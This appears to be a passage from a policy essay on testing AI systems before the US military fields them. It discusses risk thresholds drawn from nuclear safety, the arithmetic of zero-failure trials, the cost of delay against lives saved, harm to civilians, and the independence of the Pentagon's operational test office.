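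Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that a military system must meet an established limit on risk before anyone uses it, and that many AI systems would be unsafe for military use under long-established safety principles. They would not exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents.

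Khlaaf and Myers West use nuclear power as their main precedent. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop formal risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the ordinary risks of daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that competition with China is no reason to abandon such limits. They also want democratic institutions, rather than the companies that build AI, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

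Nobody has converted Starr's limit into one for targeting, but a strict limit might rule out a use because testers could not run enough trials to show that the system met it. Suppose a government required that no more than one recommended target in 10,000 be a protected building such as a hospital. By the zero-failure formula, testers would need about 30,000 independent recommendations without one such error to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A campaign of 13,000 strikes without such an error would show only that the rate was below about one in 4,300. Stored images could supply more trials, but they would need to represent the next war. If they could not, the government would have to relax the limit, find safeguards that do not depend on the model, or not use the system for that purpose.

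### What delay costs

A rough comparison shows what Hegseth and the members of Congress would have to estimate to settle their disagreement. Testing first costs

lives the new system would save each month × months of testing.

It saves

chance that the test finds a serious fault × deaths the fault would cause before anyone noticed it in use.

Suppose a new detector would save two lives a month and testing would delay it by three months, leading to six deaths it could have prevented. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the test finds a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people, testing saves four lives on average, so fielding the detector at once is better. If the fault would go unnoticed for twice as long and kill 40, testing saves eight lives on average, so testing first is better.

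Hegseth's two memos don't estimate how many lives are lost to late fielding, and GAO's review of the test office doesn't estimate how many are saved by testing. The balance between the two will also vary by system. A force under attack by a new kind of drone may lose people every week without a countermeasure, while a staff that already has a working planning tool gains less from a newer one.

Testing need not always slow adoption. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that commanders field only what has passed a test they trust, so early testing saves time later. Analysts in Somalia stopped using the first Maven models after too many false marks, which supports this argument. The Iran campaign counts against it, because commanders there relied heavily on AI without a published test of its accuracy.

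The Pentagon and its auditors largely agree that testing should start earlier. Quade wants testers involved early enough to help write requirements, and GAO's December 2025 review of test policy recommended much the same. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the congressional letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

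### How quickly failures come to light

Learning from use works best when a failure is obvious, as when a boat stalls or a rifle jams. But it can mean discovering a fault in combat, as soldiers did with the M16 rifle.

Missed detections are harder to notice, and feedback within days will not reveal them unless someone checks independently, as the guards at the hypothetical base do with the gate log. In a bombing campaign, a wrong target may go undiscovered until investigators reach the site, if they ever do.

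The strategy's measures of success could also hide failures. Usage would rise if an agent's plans improved, but also if officers stopped reading them. The required figures on mission impact could show which had happened, but only if they include rejected plans, wrong targets and missed targets.

### Who bears the harm

Hegseth's trade between acquisition risk and operational risk mainly concerns American forces. The members of Congress also write about American troops, readiness and taxpayers. Khlaaf and Myers West include civilians and international humanitarian law. The earlier comparison may therefore be between the lives of different groups. Soldiers may die because a targeting system is delayed, but if it is fielded with faults, it may kill people near the target who had no say in the decision.

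Public evidence is too limited to weigh these harms against each other. The Somalia figures do not separate Maven's effect from that of looser strike rules, and the strike total from Iran does not show which strikes relied on AI. A surveillance detector is easier to judge because the guards who benefit from earlier warning also face much of the danger if it fails.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for a safe system, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to accept a model just because its overall accuracy matches an analyst's. But if officers without the model would hit more hospitals than officers with it, withholding it would also do harm. Testers can check this by comparing officers with and without the model on each serious kind of error.

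### Whether the testers are independent

The War on the Rocks commentary reports that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. A seller knows its model well and can test it quickly, but has an incentive to choose favourable tasks. Quade wants operational testers to use more of contractors' own test data, and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Sharing data this way avoids duplicate trials but makes the final judgement depend more on evidence from interested parties.

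DOT&E's own position has changed too. Quade writes that the office has kept its independence, but when he signed the report in March 2026, he was still performing the director's duties by Hegseth's appointment, without the Senate confirmation a permanent director needs. In August 2025, the Pentagon put its research and engineering office in charge of its AI office, whose Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring. The strategy puts the same research and engineering office in charge of the board that can waive test requirements.

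Outsiders also have a harder time checking the results. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, found in mid-August that the files were still on the department's website and published its own links to them.

The older weapon cases, such as Javelin and the sensor fuzed weapon, support the claim that independent testers find faults that developers miss. They do not show that today's DOT&E could do the same for a foundation model, since its reports describe a lack of expertise in AI. A small office could still keep some independence by holding a set of tasks that no developer has seen. Running a new model on them might take a day, well within the 30-day target. Collecting the tasks takes longer, because someone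 has to record what was really on the road in haze and snow, which can take a winter.
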